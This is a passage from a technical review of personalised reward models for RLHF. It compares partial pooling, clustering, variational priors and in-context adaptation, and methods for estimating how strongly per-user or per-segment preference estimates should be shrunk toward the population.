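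Lee and colleagues' results suggest that PReF can be less accurate than a pooled reward model for new users. They tested several methods on PersonalLLM, where each artificial user's preferences combine the scores of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse version, PReF ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly for users in the training data. For new users with nine comparisons each, it ranked 81.1% correctly, compared with 90.5% for a pooled reward model.

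PReF has a ridge penalty, but a penalty's effect depends as much on its centre as on its strength. A very strong penalty centred on zero makes all the weights in w_u tiny without bringing their relative sizes closer to the population's. In the limit, the weights are proportional to the sum of the user's own feature differences, so the ranking depends only on the user's few comparisons. To pull the ranking toward everyone else's, the penalty has to be centred on the population's weights, as in Bai and colleagues' model. The choice of centre may explain part of PReF's loss on new users.

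### Clusters

Clustering sorts users into K groups and trains one reward for each group. K controls the amount of pooling, from complete pooling at K = 1 to no pooling when each user has their own group. For values of K in between, each user receives their group's reward with no individual adjustment, so the model pools completely within each group.

Suppose users fall into two equally large clusters, and 80% of choices in the first favour direct answers, compared with 30% in the second. A user picks the direct answer in three of five comparisons. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user belongs to the first cluster is 61%. A model that assigns each user to the likelier cluster would estimate this user's preference for direct answers at 80%. Averaging the two clusters' rates, weighted by the user's probability of belonging to each, gives 60%, which happens to match the user's own record.

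If the user goes on to pick the direct answer in 30 of 50 comparisons, the first cluster's probability rises to 99%, which raises the weighted estimate to 79%, even though the user has still picked the direct answer only 60% of the time. The additional data have moved the estimate away from the user's true rate. With partial pooling, the estimate would have settled near 60%.

The cluster version of P-RLHF avoids this rigidity by representing each user as a mix of five shared vectors, which makes it closer to a set of shared features. It still did worse than the ordinary reward model on the workers it trained on. This is a weak test of clustering because, with five vectors for ten workers, the workers share little. Clusters make more sense when people fall into distinct types and each person supplies too little data for a finer-grained model.

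### Priors over user vectors

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces each user's fixed parameters with a probability distribution. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons and returns a normal distribution over a short vector z. A second network, the decoder, scores a response given z. Both networks are shared, and the distribution of z is specific to the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective, averaged over users, as

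expected log probability of the user's choices − β × KL(user's distribution of z ‖ standard normal)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For one dimension of z with mean m and variance s², it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The m² term is a ridge penalty on the user's mean, so β has the same role as λ. The remaining terms discourage the encoder from giving z a smaller variance than the comparisons justify. The encoder learns from all users how far a given set of comparisons should move z, so the model can handle a new user without further training.

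Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method that Lee and colleagues propose, combines this idea with shared features. For each user it does the following.

1. The encoder turns each comparison i into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i².
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together. The result is a normal distribution whose precision, 1/σ_u², is the sum of the comparisons' precisions and whose mean is μ_u = Σ(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_i²).
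3. It compares this distribution with K learned distributions, called bases, each of which has its own reward feature. The closer the user is to a basis, the more weight its feature gets.
4. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the features.

The second step resembles the posterior mean from Bayes' rule but omits the prior's term, μ/τ². After one comparison, μ_u equals μ_1 however uncertain that comparison is, so the product gives more weight to precise evidence but does not shrink the estimate. It also treats comparisons as independent, so counting the same comparison twice would halve σ_u².

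VRF shrinks each user's distribution with a separate penalty, β × KL, as in VPL. It measures the divergence from an equal mixture of the K bases instead of from one standard normal. This encourages the distribution to stay near a basis rather than in the empty space between bases, which would also be desirable when segments fall into clusters. Lee and colleagues tried four values of β, including zero, and accuracy was highest at 0.001 on all three of their datasets.

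A user's uncertainty has less influence on the weights than one might expect. The distance in step 3 is the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations, divided by the number of dimensions, so a very uncertain user is closer to bases that are also spread out. If all the bases had the same spread, the uncertainty would add the same amount to every distance and the weights would not change. By contrast, partial pooling gives an uncertain user weights close to the population's average.

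VRF also changes the log loss. Let Δ_k be the reward gap between two responses according to feature k, and let M and S² be the mean and variance of these gaps under the user's weights. The loss for a comparison is

−log σ(M / √(1 + πS²/8))

If two equally weighted features give gaps of 3 and −1, then M = 1 and S² = 4. The ordinary formula gives a 73% probability that the user will choose the first response, while this formula gives 65%. This formula moves predictions toward 50% regardless of what the population prefers, and for given weights it never changes which response ranks higher. Because it responds to disagreement between the features, it also lowers confidence for a user whose mixed tastes are well established. In training, it reduces the influence of comparisons on which the features disagree.

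The next table shows pair accuracy with parts of VRF removed or replaced, averaged over users in the training data and new users. The PersonalLLM column uses the most diverse version of PersonalLLM.

| Version | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Plain average in step 2 | 94.9% | 62.2% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary log loss | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| No penalty for leaving the prior | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
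| One standard normal as the prior | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |

On PersonalLLM and PRISM, shrinking users toward a single standard normal performed worse than not shrinking them. A standard normal is an arbitrary centre for bases that start at random and move during training, so this result isn't evidence against shrinking toward an estimated mean.

Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons available for each new PRISM user from one to nine. VRF was the most accurate method at every number they tried. The next best method was PAL, which places each user at a point in a shared preference space. VRF's lead over PAL was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points.

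VRF's lead is largest when the model has the least data about the user, which makes the lead hard to attribute to personalisation. One comparison can't reveal much about a person, so VRF may have learned better shared features instead. Scoring users with other people's comparisons, as Eldagla and colleagues did in their swap test, would separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report such a test.

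VRF's probabilities were better calibrated than the pooled model's when data were scarce. Lee and colleagues grouped predictions into ten bins and measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. On PRISM, the gap was 8.4 percentage points for the pooled model and 2.7 for VRF. On TL;DR, it was 13.5 for the pooled model and 7.6 for VRF with 100 training comparisons per user, but roughly 12 for both with 150. The pooled model ranked 60% of PRISM pairs correctly, yet its log loss was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. It was badly overconfident, and dividing all its reward differences by one constant might have removed much of VRF's advantage.

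### Posterior collapse

A model with a learned prior can fail by shrinking every user's estimate completely. In VPL, the KL penalty is zero when the encoder returns the standard normal for everyone. The decoder sees the full prompt and response, so it can predict most choices without z. If the decoder learns to ignore z early in training, the encoder can stop encoding differences between users, which removes the penalty without making predictions worse. Every user then has the same reward, however much feedback they give. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, and Kim and Kim say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

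They detect it by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. Their hardest dataset, UF-P-4, has four types of artificial user, who judge responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, VPL had no active units at any of three values of β. It ranked 57.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for the pooled Bradley–Terry model. VPL collapsed in the same way with a language model of 8 billion parameters.

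Weakening the pull doesn't reliably prevent this. With only two types of user, the smaller model had 0% active units at the lowest β, 88% at ten times that value and 14% at a hundred times. Accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.4%, and the pooled model scored 62.3%. An encoder with active units therefore distinguishes between users, but the distinctions may not help predict their choices.

Kim and Kim's remedy pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who makes every choice the other way. It adds a loss that pushes the encoder to give the two opposite means and equal variances, which an encoder that returns the same distribution for everyone can't do. The loss depends only on the direction of the mean, not its length, so it encourages the encoder to use the user's data without fixing how far the data move the estimate. With two further changes to the networks, the method kept about 77% to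 82% of units active on UF-P-4 with the smaller model and raised accuracy to 61.6%.

The users in that experiment were designed to differ, so collapse was certainly a mistake. On a dataset where people share the same preferences, giving everyone the same reward would be correct. A builder who finds no active units can't tell from the count alone whether the encoder missed real differences or there were none to find. Planting an artificial difference in the data, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would show whether the encoder can detect it.

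### In-context adaptation

A builder can put a user's past choices in the prompt of a language model and ask it which of two new responses the user would prefer, instead of fitting parameters for that user. Only the prompt text is then specific to the user, because all users share the same parameters. P-GenRM works partly in this way.

The model may have learned to shrink its estimates toward the population even though no setting controls the shrinkage. If developers train it on the histories of many users to predict each choice from the earlier ones, it can minimise the log loss only by averaging over all the preferences that could have produced a history, with more weight on those that are common among users. That average is partial pooling with the training population as the shared prior. A model trained this way should stay close to the population's view after one choice and move away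 from it as choices accumulate. A general-purpose language model hasn't had this training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to shrink estimates by the right amount.

Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each of their artificial users and asked for predictions. Both models performed at chance, while the reward features reached about 70% with the same ten comparisons. Both models date from 2024, and the users' tastes were arbitrary combinations of properties such as the number of adverbs. Newer models may do better, particularly with people whose tastes resemble something in the models' training data. Still, the result shows that a model won't necessarily use feedback placed in its prompt.

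### Reward models with no segment term

An ordinary reward model can't treat two raters differently, but it can use the prompts to learn that people want shorter answers to one kind of question. Even if the model has no term for that kind of question, training limits the effect of patterns that appear in few examples.

One reason is that training stops early. Take a simplified model with one parameter for each pattern, where the patterns never overlap and the loss is the squared error. Gradient descent starts every parameter at zero. If a pattern occurs in a fraction f of the examples, then after t steps with learning rate η its parameter has covered this share of the distance to the value that fits best:

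1 − (1 − ηf)^t

When the estimate for a pattern found in half the examples has moved 99% of the way to its final value, the estimate for one found in 0.5% of them has moved about 4.5% of the way. This fraction acts like a shrinkage weight. It is low for rare patterns and rises with further training, so the number of passes through the data and the learning rate control how much the estimates are shrunk.

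Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. In the same simplified model, it amounts to a ridge penalty of strength λ, and after long training a pattern reaches a share f/(f + λ) of its best-fitting value. With λ = 0.01, that share is 98% for the common pattern and 33% for the rare one. The formula has the same form as ω = n/(n + 4/τ²), but one λ applies to every pattern in the network, whether or not segments differ in that pattern.

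Real reward models differ from this description. The patterns they learn share parameters, so training on common prompts also changes predictions for rare ones. They usually start from a trained language model, so stopping early keeps them close to that model's behaviour. Many developers also use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. As a result, a parameter that matters only for rare examples moves further than it would in plain gradient descent.

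Weight decay may have very little effect at the settings common in fine-tuning. At each step, AdamW's decay multiplies a weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. For PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of at most 0.00002, a decay coefficient of 0.01 or less, and five passes over about 36,000 comparisons in batches of eight. Decay alone would shrink a weight by less than 0.5% over all 22,500 steps. The length of training should matter far more at such settings.

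None of these studies varied the length of training or the weight decay and then measured accuracy on rare kinds of prompt, so they provide no direct evidence about rare segments. The InstructGPT reward model overfitted in a single pass when its pairs were shuffled together, which suggests that developers can't simply train for longer to recover rare patterns. Developers can check a particular model by saving it at several points during training and computing the log loss on held-out comparisons for each kind of prompt. If the loss for rare prompts is still falling when the overall loss starts to rise, stopping where the overall loss is lowest shrinks the estimates for rare prompts too much.

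## Choosing the strength of shrinkage

All the weights in the six-segment example depend on τ² = 0.108. A builder has to estimate τ², and the standard methods can give very different estimates when there are few segments. On those six segments, the methods below give values from 0.05 to 0.24, so the weight on segment 6's own data ranges from 0.14 to 0.38.

### Subtracting the noise

The method of moments estimates τ² by measuring the scatter of the segments' own estimates and subtracting the scatter that noise alone would produce.

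In the unweighted version, which PEBS uses, τ² is the variance of the estimates minus the average V. The six log-odds have a variance of 0.312 and an average V of 0.125, so τ² = 0.187.

The precision-weighted version, which DerSimonian and Laird developed for combining medical studies, gives more influence to segments with more data. With J segments, w = 1/V, and m the average of the estimates weighted by w (0.66 here), the formulas are

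Q = Σ w(y − m)²

τ² = (Q − (J − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = (18.7 − 5) / 126.7 = 0.108

If all the segments had the same true value, Q would average J − 1 = 5, so only the excess over 5 counts as real variation. *Family-Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* uses this estimator to shrink the averages of patient subgroups, citing how little computation it needs.

Segment 6 gets a weight of 0.21 with τ² = 0.108 and 0.32 with τ² = 0.187. The two estimates of τ² differ because segments 5 and 6, with 30 of the 780 comparisons, account for 83% of the squared deviations in the unweighted version but 34% of Q in the weighted one. Both versions are unbiased before negative values are set to zero, and neither requires the true values to be normally distributed. The weighted version is more precise when τ² is small compared with the sampling variances, and the unweighted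 version is more precise when τ² is large.

Both versions depend on an accurate V. If repeated judgements by the same raters had doubled every V in the example without the builder noticing, the correct weighted estimate of τ² would be 0.069 instead of 0.108, and segment 6's weight would be 0.08 instead of 0.21. A V that is too small raises ω both directly and by making the estimate of τ² too large.

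### Why a few segments aren't enough

Each segment provides only one observation of how far true values lie from the mean, so collecting more comparisons from the same segments can't reduce the standard error of τ² below a certain limit. For normally distributed values, that limit is √(2/(J − 1)) times τ², reached when every segment has unlimited data and V is zero. It is 63% of τ² for six segments and 4% for the 1,394 raters in Raj's analysis of PRISM.

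A 95% confidence interval for τ² in the six-segment example runs from 0.013 to 1.65. It contains every τ² for which Σ(y − μ)²/(τ² + V) falls within the central 95% of a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. Segment 6's weight could therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.80. Segment 5's estimated preference for direct answers is 63% at the lower end of the interval and 42% at the upper end, so we can't tell from these data which kind of answer the segment prefers. A builder with so few segments should compute the estimates at several values of τ² and note which conclusions change.

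When the estimates scatter less than noise alone would produce, the moment formula gives a negative estimate of τ². The usual remedy is to set it to zero, which always brings it closer to the true value, since the true value can't be negative. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* shows that doing this in Stein's equal-variance setting produces the positive-part James–Stein estimator, which never pulls an estimate past the common point.

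An estimate of τ² = 0 makes every ω zero, however much data a segment has. In the six-segment example, the shared mean would replace segment 1's own estimate of 0.9, which is based on 400 comparisons. The formula ωV would also give segment 1 a posterior variance of zero. With these six sampling variances, the weighted estimator would return zero 58% of the time if the segments were identical, and about 10% of the time if the true τ² were 0.108. A zero estimate from so few segments is therefore weak evidence that they are identical.

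### Maximum likelihood and its restricted version

If the noise and the true values are both normal, each estimate y is normal with mean μ and variance τ² + V. Maximum likelihood chooses the μ and τ² that make the observed estimates most probable. *Estimation in multi-arm two-stage trials with treatment selection and time-to-event endpoint* describes an iterative procedure, which it credits to Morris:

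1. Guess τ².
2. Give each segment the weight w = 1/(τ² + V).
3. Replace τ² with Σ w[(y − μ)² − V] / Σw, where μ is the current shared mean.
4. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until τ² stops changing.

The paper presents the result as the maximum likelihood estimate, but when the sampling variances differ, exact maximum likelihood uses w² instead of w in step 3. On the six segments, the procedure as written gives 0.094 and exact maximum likelihood gives 0.069.

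Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate τ² when there are few segments, because it measures deviations from a mean fitted to the same estimates, and these are smaller on average than deviations from the true mean. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this by adding 1/Σw to the exact version of step 3, which raises the estimate of τ² to 0.102. The correction is negligible when there are many segments.

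Raj used REML to check PEBS's moment estimates on PRISM, and the two methods differed by 3.5% for the slope variance and 11.1% for the offset variance. An 11% change in the offset variance shifts the weight of a rater with six ratings by less than 0.03, which raises that rater's expected squared error by about 0.3%. With as many raters as PRISM has, the choice between these two methods hardly matters.

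Likelihood has an important advantage for sparse votes because it can include segments whose raters all agree. These segments have infinite log-odds, so the formulas above cannot use them, and dropping them would discard some of the strongest evidence that segments differ. The builder can compute the probability of each segment's votes, averaged over the shared prior for θ, and choose the μ and τ² that maximise the product of these probabilities across segments. Software for logistic regression with random effects does this, but it usually approximates the average, and the approximation can be poor when segments have only a few votes each.

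### Putting a prior on τ

A full Bayesian analysis treats τ as another unknown, updates a prior on it with the data, and averages the segments' estimates over all plausible values of τ. Truncation doesn't arise, since the posterior never puts all its probability on zero, and the intervals for each segment include the uncertainty about τ. This takes more computing and requires choosing a prior.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends a uniform prior on τ, the standard deviation between groups (here, segments), or a half-t prior when there are few groups. A half-t prior is the positive half of a t distribution centred on zero. With few groups, a uniform prior leaves too much probability on very large values of τ. For large τ, the likelihood falls like 1/τ^(J − 1), where J is the number of groups. With two segments, the posterior under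 a uniform prior therefore has infinite total area, and the analysis fails.

Gelman also warns against the inverse-gamma prior on τ², which many analysts had used because they thought it was uninformative. Its density drops to zero as τ² approaches zero, so when the data are compatible with a small τ², the result depends on exactly where the drop occurs. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy, a member of the half-t family, should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. In simulations from *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of τ in most settings, while inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

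Gelman's advice has since changed. A post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with scale 1. For builders who want a single value of τ instead of a full posterior, it suggests a gamma prior that is roughly proportional to τ near zero. This prior keeps the most probable τ above zero but lets it come arbitrarily close to zero if the data require it. For the six segments, multiplying the restricted likelihood by τ moves its peak from 0.32 to 0.43.

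HUMAINE's prior is much tighter. Petrova and colleagues gave each demographic axis its own τ, with an exponential prior of rate 12 and therefore a mean of 1/12. To see what this implies for a comparison, recall that their model scales the demographic adjustments by 1/√3. It then sets the probabilities that A wins and that B wins proportional to e^η and e^(−η), where η is A's advantage, so the log-odds of A winning rather than B are 2η. If each language model's adjustment has a standard deviation of 1/12, the standard deviation of the log-odds from one axis is

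2 × (1/√3) × √2 × (1/12) = 0.136

At the prior mean, belonging to a typical age group shifts the log-odds of preferring one language model over another by about 0.14, which turns a 50% preference into 53.4%. This calculation ignores the centring of adjustments within each axis, which would lower the shift in log-odds to 0.11 for an axis with three groups.

HUMAINE's dataset is large enough to outweigh its prior if groups differ more than the prior implies, but with little data the prior would largely determine the result. Converted to the log-odds scale, HUMAINE's prior gives the six-segment example a posterior median τ of 0.23 and an average weight of 0.14 for segment 6. The half-normal prior with scale 1 gives a median of 0.40 and an average weight of 0.32. Someone who copies a prior from a larger project should therefore work out what it implies for a single comparison and rerun the analysis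 with a wider prior.

### Minimising an estimate of the error

The likelihood methods choose τ² to describe how the true values are distributed, although a builder mostly cares about the error of the shrunk estimates. Xie, Kou and Brown (2012), in *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model*, choose the strength of shrinkage by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. For a segment with weight ω and a fixed shared mean μ, it is

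(1 − ω)²(y − μ)² + (2ω − 1)V

This expression doesn't contain the true value θ, but on average it equals the expected squared error of the shrunk estimate. With ω = 1 it reduces to V, the error of the segment's own estimate. With ω = 0 it is (y − μ)² − V, the squared distance from the shared mean minus the part due to noise. The builder sets ω = τ²/(τ² + V) in every segment, adds up the results and picks the τ² with the lowest total. For the six segments, with μ held at 0.51, this τ² is 0.24.

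That is more than three times the maximum likelihood estimate. Apart from truncation, exact maximum likelihood and SURE both choose the τ² that satisfies

Σ c × [(y − μ)² / (τ² + V) − 1] = 0

but they give the segments different weights c. Maximum likelihood uses c = 1/(τ² + V), which gives 13% of the total to segments 5 and 6. SURE uses c = (1 − ω)², which gives them 87%, because τ² has the most effect on the estimates of sparse segments. Those two segments lie far from the mean, so SURE returns a larger τ².

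This difference matters if sparse segments vary more than data-rich ones. In a preference dataset, the segments with the most data could be groups of English speakers from similar countries. Maximum likelihood would then base its estimate of the variation between segments mainly on these similar groups and shrink the other segments too much. SURE avoids this because it assumes nothing about how the true values are distributed or whether they are related to the amount of data. *Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Two-Way Cross-Classified Model* similarly prefers a criterion tied directly to the estimation error over the likelihood of an assumed hierarchical model.

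Baseball is an example of such a relationship, since better hitters usually get more at-bats. *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) applied estimators of this type to batting records from the 2005 season. Their predictions were very competitive with those of the alternatives, which the paper attributes mainly to features of the data that violate the assumptions of classical empirical Bayes.

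SURE assumes normal noise with known V, although Xie and colleagues report that the good properties of their estimators don't depend heavily on normality. SURE's main weakness is that its error estimate is noisy. *Empirical Bayes, SURE and Sparse Normal Mean Models* (2017) shows that this noise can dominate when the true differences are small relative to the number of segments, and suggests using marginal likelihood then. In the six-segment example, the answer of 0.24 depends mostly on two segments, with 20 and 10 comparisons, so it deserves little confidence.

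| Method | τ² | ω, segment 6 | Assumes, besides the right V | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted moments | 0.187 | 0.32 | Noise unrelated to true values | Noisy segments dominate |
| Precision-weighted moments | 0.108 | 0.21 | Noise unrelated to true values | Returns zero by chance |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.069 | 0.15 | Normal noise and true values | Too low with few segments |
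| REML | 0.102 | 0.20 | Normal noise and true values | Returns zero by chance |
| Full Bayes, half-normal prior | 0.16 | 0.32 | The above, and a prior on τ | Prior decides when data are few |
| Full Bayes, HUMAINE's prior | 0.05 | 0.14 | The above, and a prior on τ | Prior decides when data are few |
| SURE | 0.24 | 0.38 | Normal noise | Unstable with few segments |

(The full Bayes rows give the posterior median of τ² and the average weight.)

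For a large set of raters, REML or either moment estimator is usually adequate. Comparing the result with SURE takes little computation and helps show whether raters with little data vary more than the rest. With fewer than about ten segments, a full Bayesian analysis under two or three different priors reflects the uncertainty better than any single value.

### What prior a ridge setting implies

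When shrinkage happens during training, the builder usually sets a penalty λ instead of τ². The conversion depends on how the code averages. If it adds up the log loss over comparisons and the penalty λd² over users, the implied prior variance is 1/(2λ), as in the five-rater case. Many implementations instead minimise

average log loss over comparisons + λ × (average of d² over users)

Multiplying everything by the total number of comparisons doesn't change the solution, but it turns the average loss into a sum and the penalty into λn × Σd², where n is the mean number of comparisons per user. The prior variance is therefore

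τ² = 1 / (2λn)

The same λ shrinks estimates more on a dataset with more comparisons per user. With λ = 0.01 and an average of 50 comparisons per user, τ² is 1, and the five raters who unanimously chose B get an estimated preference for B of 68%. If other users then supply enough data to raise the average to 250, τ² falls to 0.2 and their estimate drops to 43%. The model then ranks A first for these five raters, although their votes haven't changed.

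Eldagla and colleagues average in this way. They tuned λ_δ to 10 on Community Alignment, where their split left roughly 135 training pairs per user, and used the same value for several of their experiments on PRISM, which has roughly 15 per user. The implied prior variance is about 0.0004 on Community Alignment and 0.003 on PRISM, nine times as large. These variances apply to each of the 4,096 coordinates of a user's reward direction, so they aren't comparable with a τ² for one log-odds. They also found no individual benefit with the penalty removed, so the conversion doesn't overturn that finding.

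A builder can keep the prior the same as the dataset grows by fixing τ² and computing λ = 1/(2nτ²) for each training run. If the code averages the loss but sums the penalty over users, n has to be the total number of comparisons, not the mean per user.

### Cross-validation and what to hold out

Cross-validation needs no formula for V and works for neural networks. The builder trains the model with several values of λ, computes log loss rather than pair accuracy on held-out data, and keeps the λ with the lowest loss.

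The choice of held-out data decides what the test measures.

| Held out | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Random comparisons | How well does the model predict more choices by the same people about the same material? |
| Whole conversations | Does what it learned about a person carry over to a new conversation? |
| Whole users | How well does it adapt to somebody new after a given amount of feedback? |
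| The latest data | Do the estimates still hold later? |

Random splits usually favour too little shrinkage. Suppose raters' long-run offsets have a variance of 100, each conversation adds a temporary shift with a variance of 50, and individual ratings have a noise variance of 500. A rater has given six ratings, all in one conversation. The best weight on the rater's own average is 150/(150 + 83) = 0.64 for predicting another rating from that conversation, but 100/(150 + 83) = 0.43 for predicting one from a new conversation, because the temporary shift no longer helps. Random splits would select a weight close to 0.64, although a deployed system usually needs 0.43.

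A test that holds out whole users has to reveal a few of each person's comparisons and predict the rest, as Eldagla and colleagues did with 5 to 50 pairs, because someone with no feedback gets the shared value whatever τ² is. Of the four tests, only the one on later dates can detect changes in people's tastes or in the responses they are shown.

Even with the right split, the total loss may barely reflect performance on sparse segments. Segments 1 and 2 of the six-segment example supply 77% of the comparisons, and their weights are high for any reasonable τ², so the total loss would barely change with λ. Averaging the loss within each segment first helps, but sparse segments have few comparisons to hold out. A builder can also take well-supplied segments, hide all but ten comparisons in each during training, and test on the hidden ones. This tests the shrinkage of sparse estimates directly,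 if the well-supplied segments vary about as much as the sparse ones.

Differences between training runs can also hide the effect of λ. Eldagla and colleagues trained 33 models to choose their learning rate and penalties. Changing the random starting point moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by only about 0.1 points. They therefore started every run from the same initial values so that a lucky start would not determine which setting they chose. If the best λ lies at the edge of the grid, as it did in their search, the builder should extend the grid before trusting that value.

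### Re-estimating τ² as feedback arrives

A system that keeps collecting feedback can update τ² as it goes. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) developed such a method, IntelligentPooling, in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*. They applied it to a phone app that decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk. The reward was the number of steps in the next half hour, on a log scale.

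Tomkins and colleagues model each user's parameters as the sum of a population part and a personal deviation, both with normal priors. At every update, their method chooses the variance of the deviations and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood of all the rewards seen so far. If users respond alike, the estimated variance of the deviations shrinks and the method pools more. The prior on the population part is fixed in advance because its influence fades as data accumulate, whereas the variance of the deviations continues to affect how much the method pools and is hard to guess beforehand.

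IntelligentPooling was tested in 50 simulated trials of 32 users each, for three kinds of population. The users were identical in the first, formed two groups with opposite needs in the second, and varied smoothly in the third. Averaged over the populations, IntelligentPooling's regret, the expected reward lost by choosing the worse action, was 26% lower than that of Gang of Bandits, a method that requires a map of which users are similar.

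With two groups of users, IntelligentPooling sent the suggestion 59% of the time to those who generally benefited from it and 36% of the time to those who generally didn't. The rates were 49% and 46% with complete pooling, and 65% and 49% with a separate model for each user. The gap between the groups was largest with IntelligentPooling.

In a later live pilot, the method made decisions for ten people using their data and data from ten earlier participants. The more data a person had, the more the method's decisions differed from those of complete pooling (correlation 0.56, p < 0.1). This shows that the method ran in practice and personalised somewhat, but the pilot was too small to show whether anyone walked more. Step counts are also a more direct measurement than preferences, so the study supports updating τ² in general rather than any particular gain for reward models.

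### How much an estimated τ² costs PEBS

Raj compares PEBS with an "oracle" that knows the true τ². For the slopes, he proves that

PEBS's risk ≤ (1 + c/J) × oracle's risk + a term that shrinks exponentially as J grows

where risk means expected squared error and J is the number of raters. The constant c is at most (64/3)(1 + M)², and M is the largest ratio of V to τ² among the raters. The proof requires a normal distribution of true slopes, known sampling variances, a known shared slope, and a τ² estimated from a separate set of raters.

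The bound shows that the extra risk from estimating τ² disappears as raters are added, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of that risk. M is about 4 on PRISM, so c can be as large as 533. With 1,394 raters, the first term alone allows a risk 38% above the oracle's.

Raj therefore also simulated the version of PEBS he uses, which estimates τ² from the same raters it corrects. With 1,394 simulated raters, its risk was 0.2% above the oracle's on average and 1.7% above in the worst of 100 runs. With 100 raters, the average excess was 3.9%, but it reached 92% in one run. The simulated slopes and noise followed the model's assumptions, so real data could produce a larger excess.

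### Forecasting the gain from a pilot

A builder can use the same variances to judge whether individual corrections are worth fitting at all. Partial pooling lowers the expected squared error of a rater's offset from τ² to ωV, a reduction of ωτ². Raj's forecast averages this reduction over raters and adds the matching term for slopes, multiplied by the variance of the reward model's scores for each rater's responses.

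For PRISM's offsets, τ² = 115.7 and a rater with 46 ratings has ω = 0.91, which reduces the squared error by 105. The squared error with one global correction is 25.52², or 651, so this is a 16% reduction in squared error and about an 8.4% reduction in RMSE. Raj's full forecast for PRISM was 8.43%, and the observed gain was 8.58%.

Raj's forecasts for the other datasets with continuous ratings were equally close, but he checked them by leaving out one rating at a time, so they predict the gain only within familiar conversations. On PRISM, the gain in new conversations was only 5.9%. For OASST2, he forecast a gain of 8.37% and observed 8.33%, but the gain was 1.21% in his main comparison, which used a different protocol, predictor and sample of authors. For one dataset, with ratings grouped by Reddit forum, every ω was close to 1, and Raj notes that an exact match there is uninformative.

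A pilot also has to include enough raters. With 50 raters and 20 ratings each, the standard error of PRISM's offset variance would be about 29, a quarter of its value, and the forecast would be uncertain by at least as much. If each rater judged several conversations, the builder could estimate the lasting and temporary parts of the offset separately and forecast the gain for new conversations from the lasting part alone.

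## What shrinkage does to estimates for rare cases

Raj's forecast gives the average gain over all raters, which can be positive even if some raters lose. Segments with little data and unusual preferences lose the most. For such a segment, the shrunk estimate can be further from the truth than the noisy estimate from the segment's own data, and can be wrong about which response the segment prefers.

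### Few data and unusual preferences

A rare case can be sparse, unusual or both. A segment is sparse if it has little data, which makes its sampling variance V large. It is unusual if its true value θ lies far from the shared mean μ. In PRISM, a person who gave only six ratings may rate typically, and the harshest rater may be someone who gave 144.

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in the offsets of four raters. It uses Raj's variances for PRISM, with τ² = 115.7 and V equal to 552 divided by the number of ratings. Distances and errors are in points on the 100-point scale.

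| Ratings | True distance from the mean | Error of the rater's own average | Error of the shared mean | Error of the shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 144 | 30 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 30 | 9.6 | 30.0 | 14.3 |

With 144 ratings, shrinkage hardly changes anything, even for the very unusual rater. With six ratings, it removes much of the error for the ordinary rater but makes the unusual rater's error about 50% larger. Shrinkage moves the unusual rater's estimate 44% of the way toward a mean that is 30 points from their true value, which adds 13 points of bias.

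With only six ratings from each, it is hard to tell a very harsh rater from a milder one. Suppose a rater's six ratings average 30 points below the mean, and the shrunk estimate is 17 points below it, with a posterior standard deviation of 7. If true offsets are normally distributed, only about 3% of raters with this result have a true offset of 30 or more points below the mean. The rest are milder raters whose first six ratings happened to be low. Separating the two groups would take more ratings than a sparse segment has.

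### The two break-even distances

The weight ω minimises the expected squared error averaged over segments. To see what it does to one segment, hold that segment's true value fixed and write D for its distance from the shared mean, θ − μ. The expected squared error of the shrunk estimate is then

ω²V + (1 − ω)²D²

The segment's own estimate has an expected squared error of V, so shrinkage beats it when the expression above is less than V. Rearranging gives D² < V(1 + ω)/(1 − ω), and substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + V) gives

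D² < 2τ² + V

Complete pooling has a squared error of D². Shrinkage beats it when D² > ωV/(2 − ω), which becomes

D² > Vτ² / (τ² + 2V)

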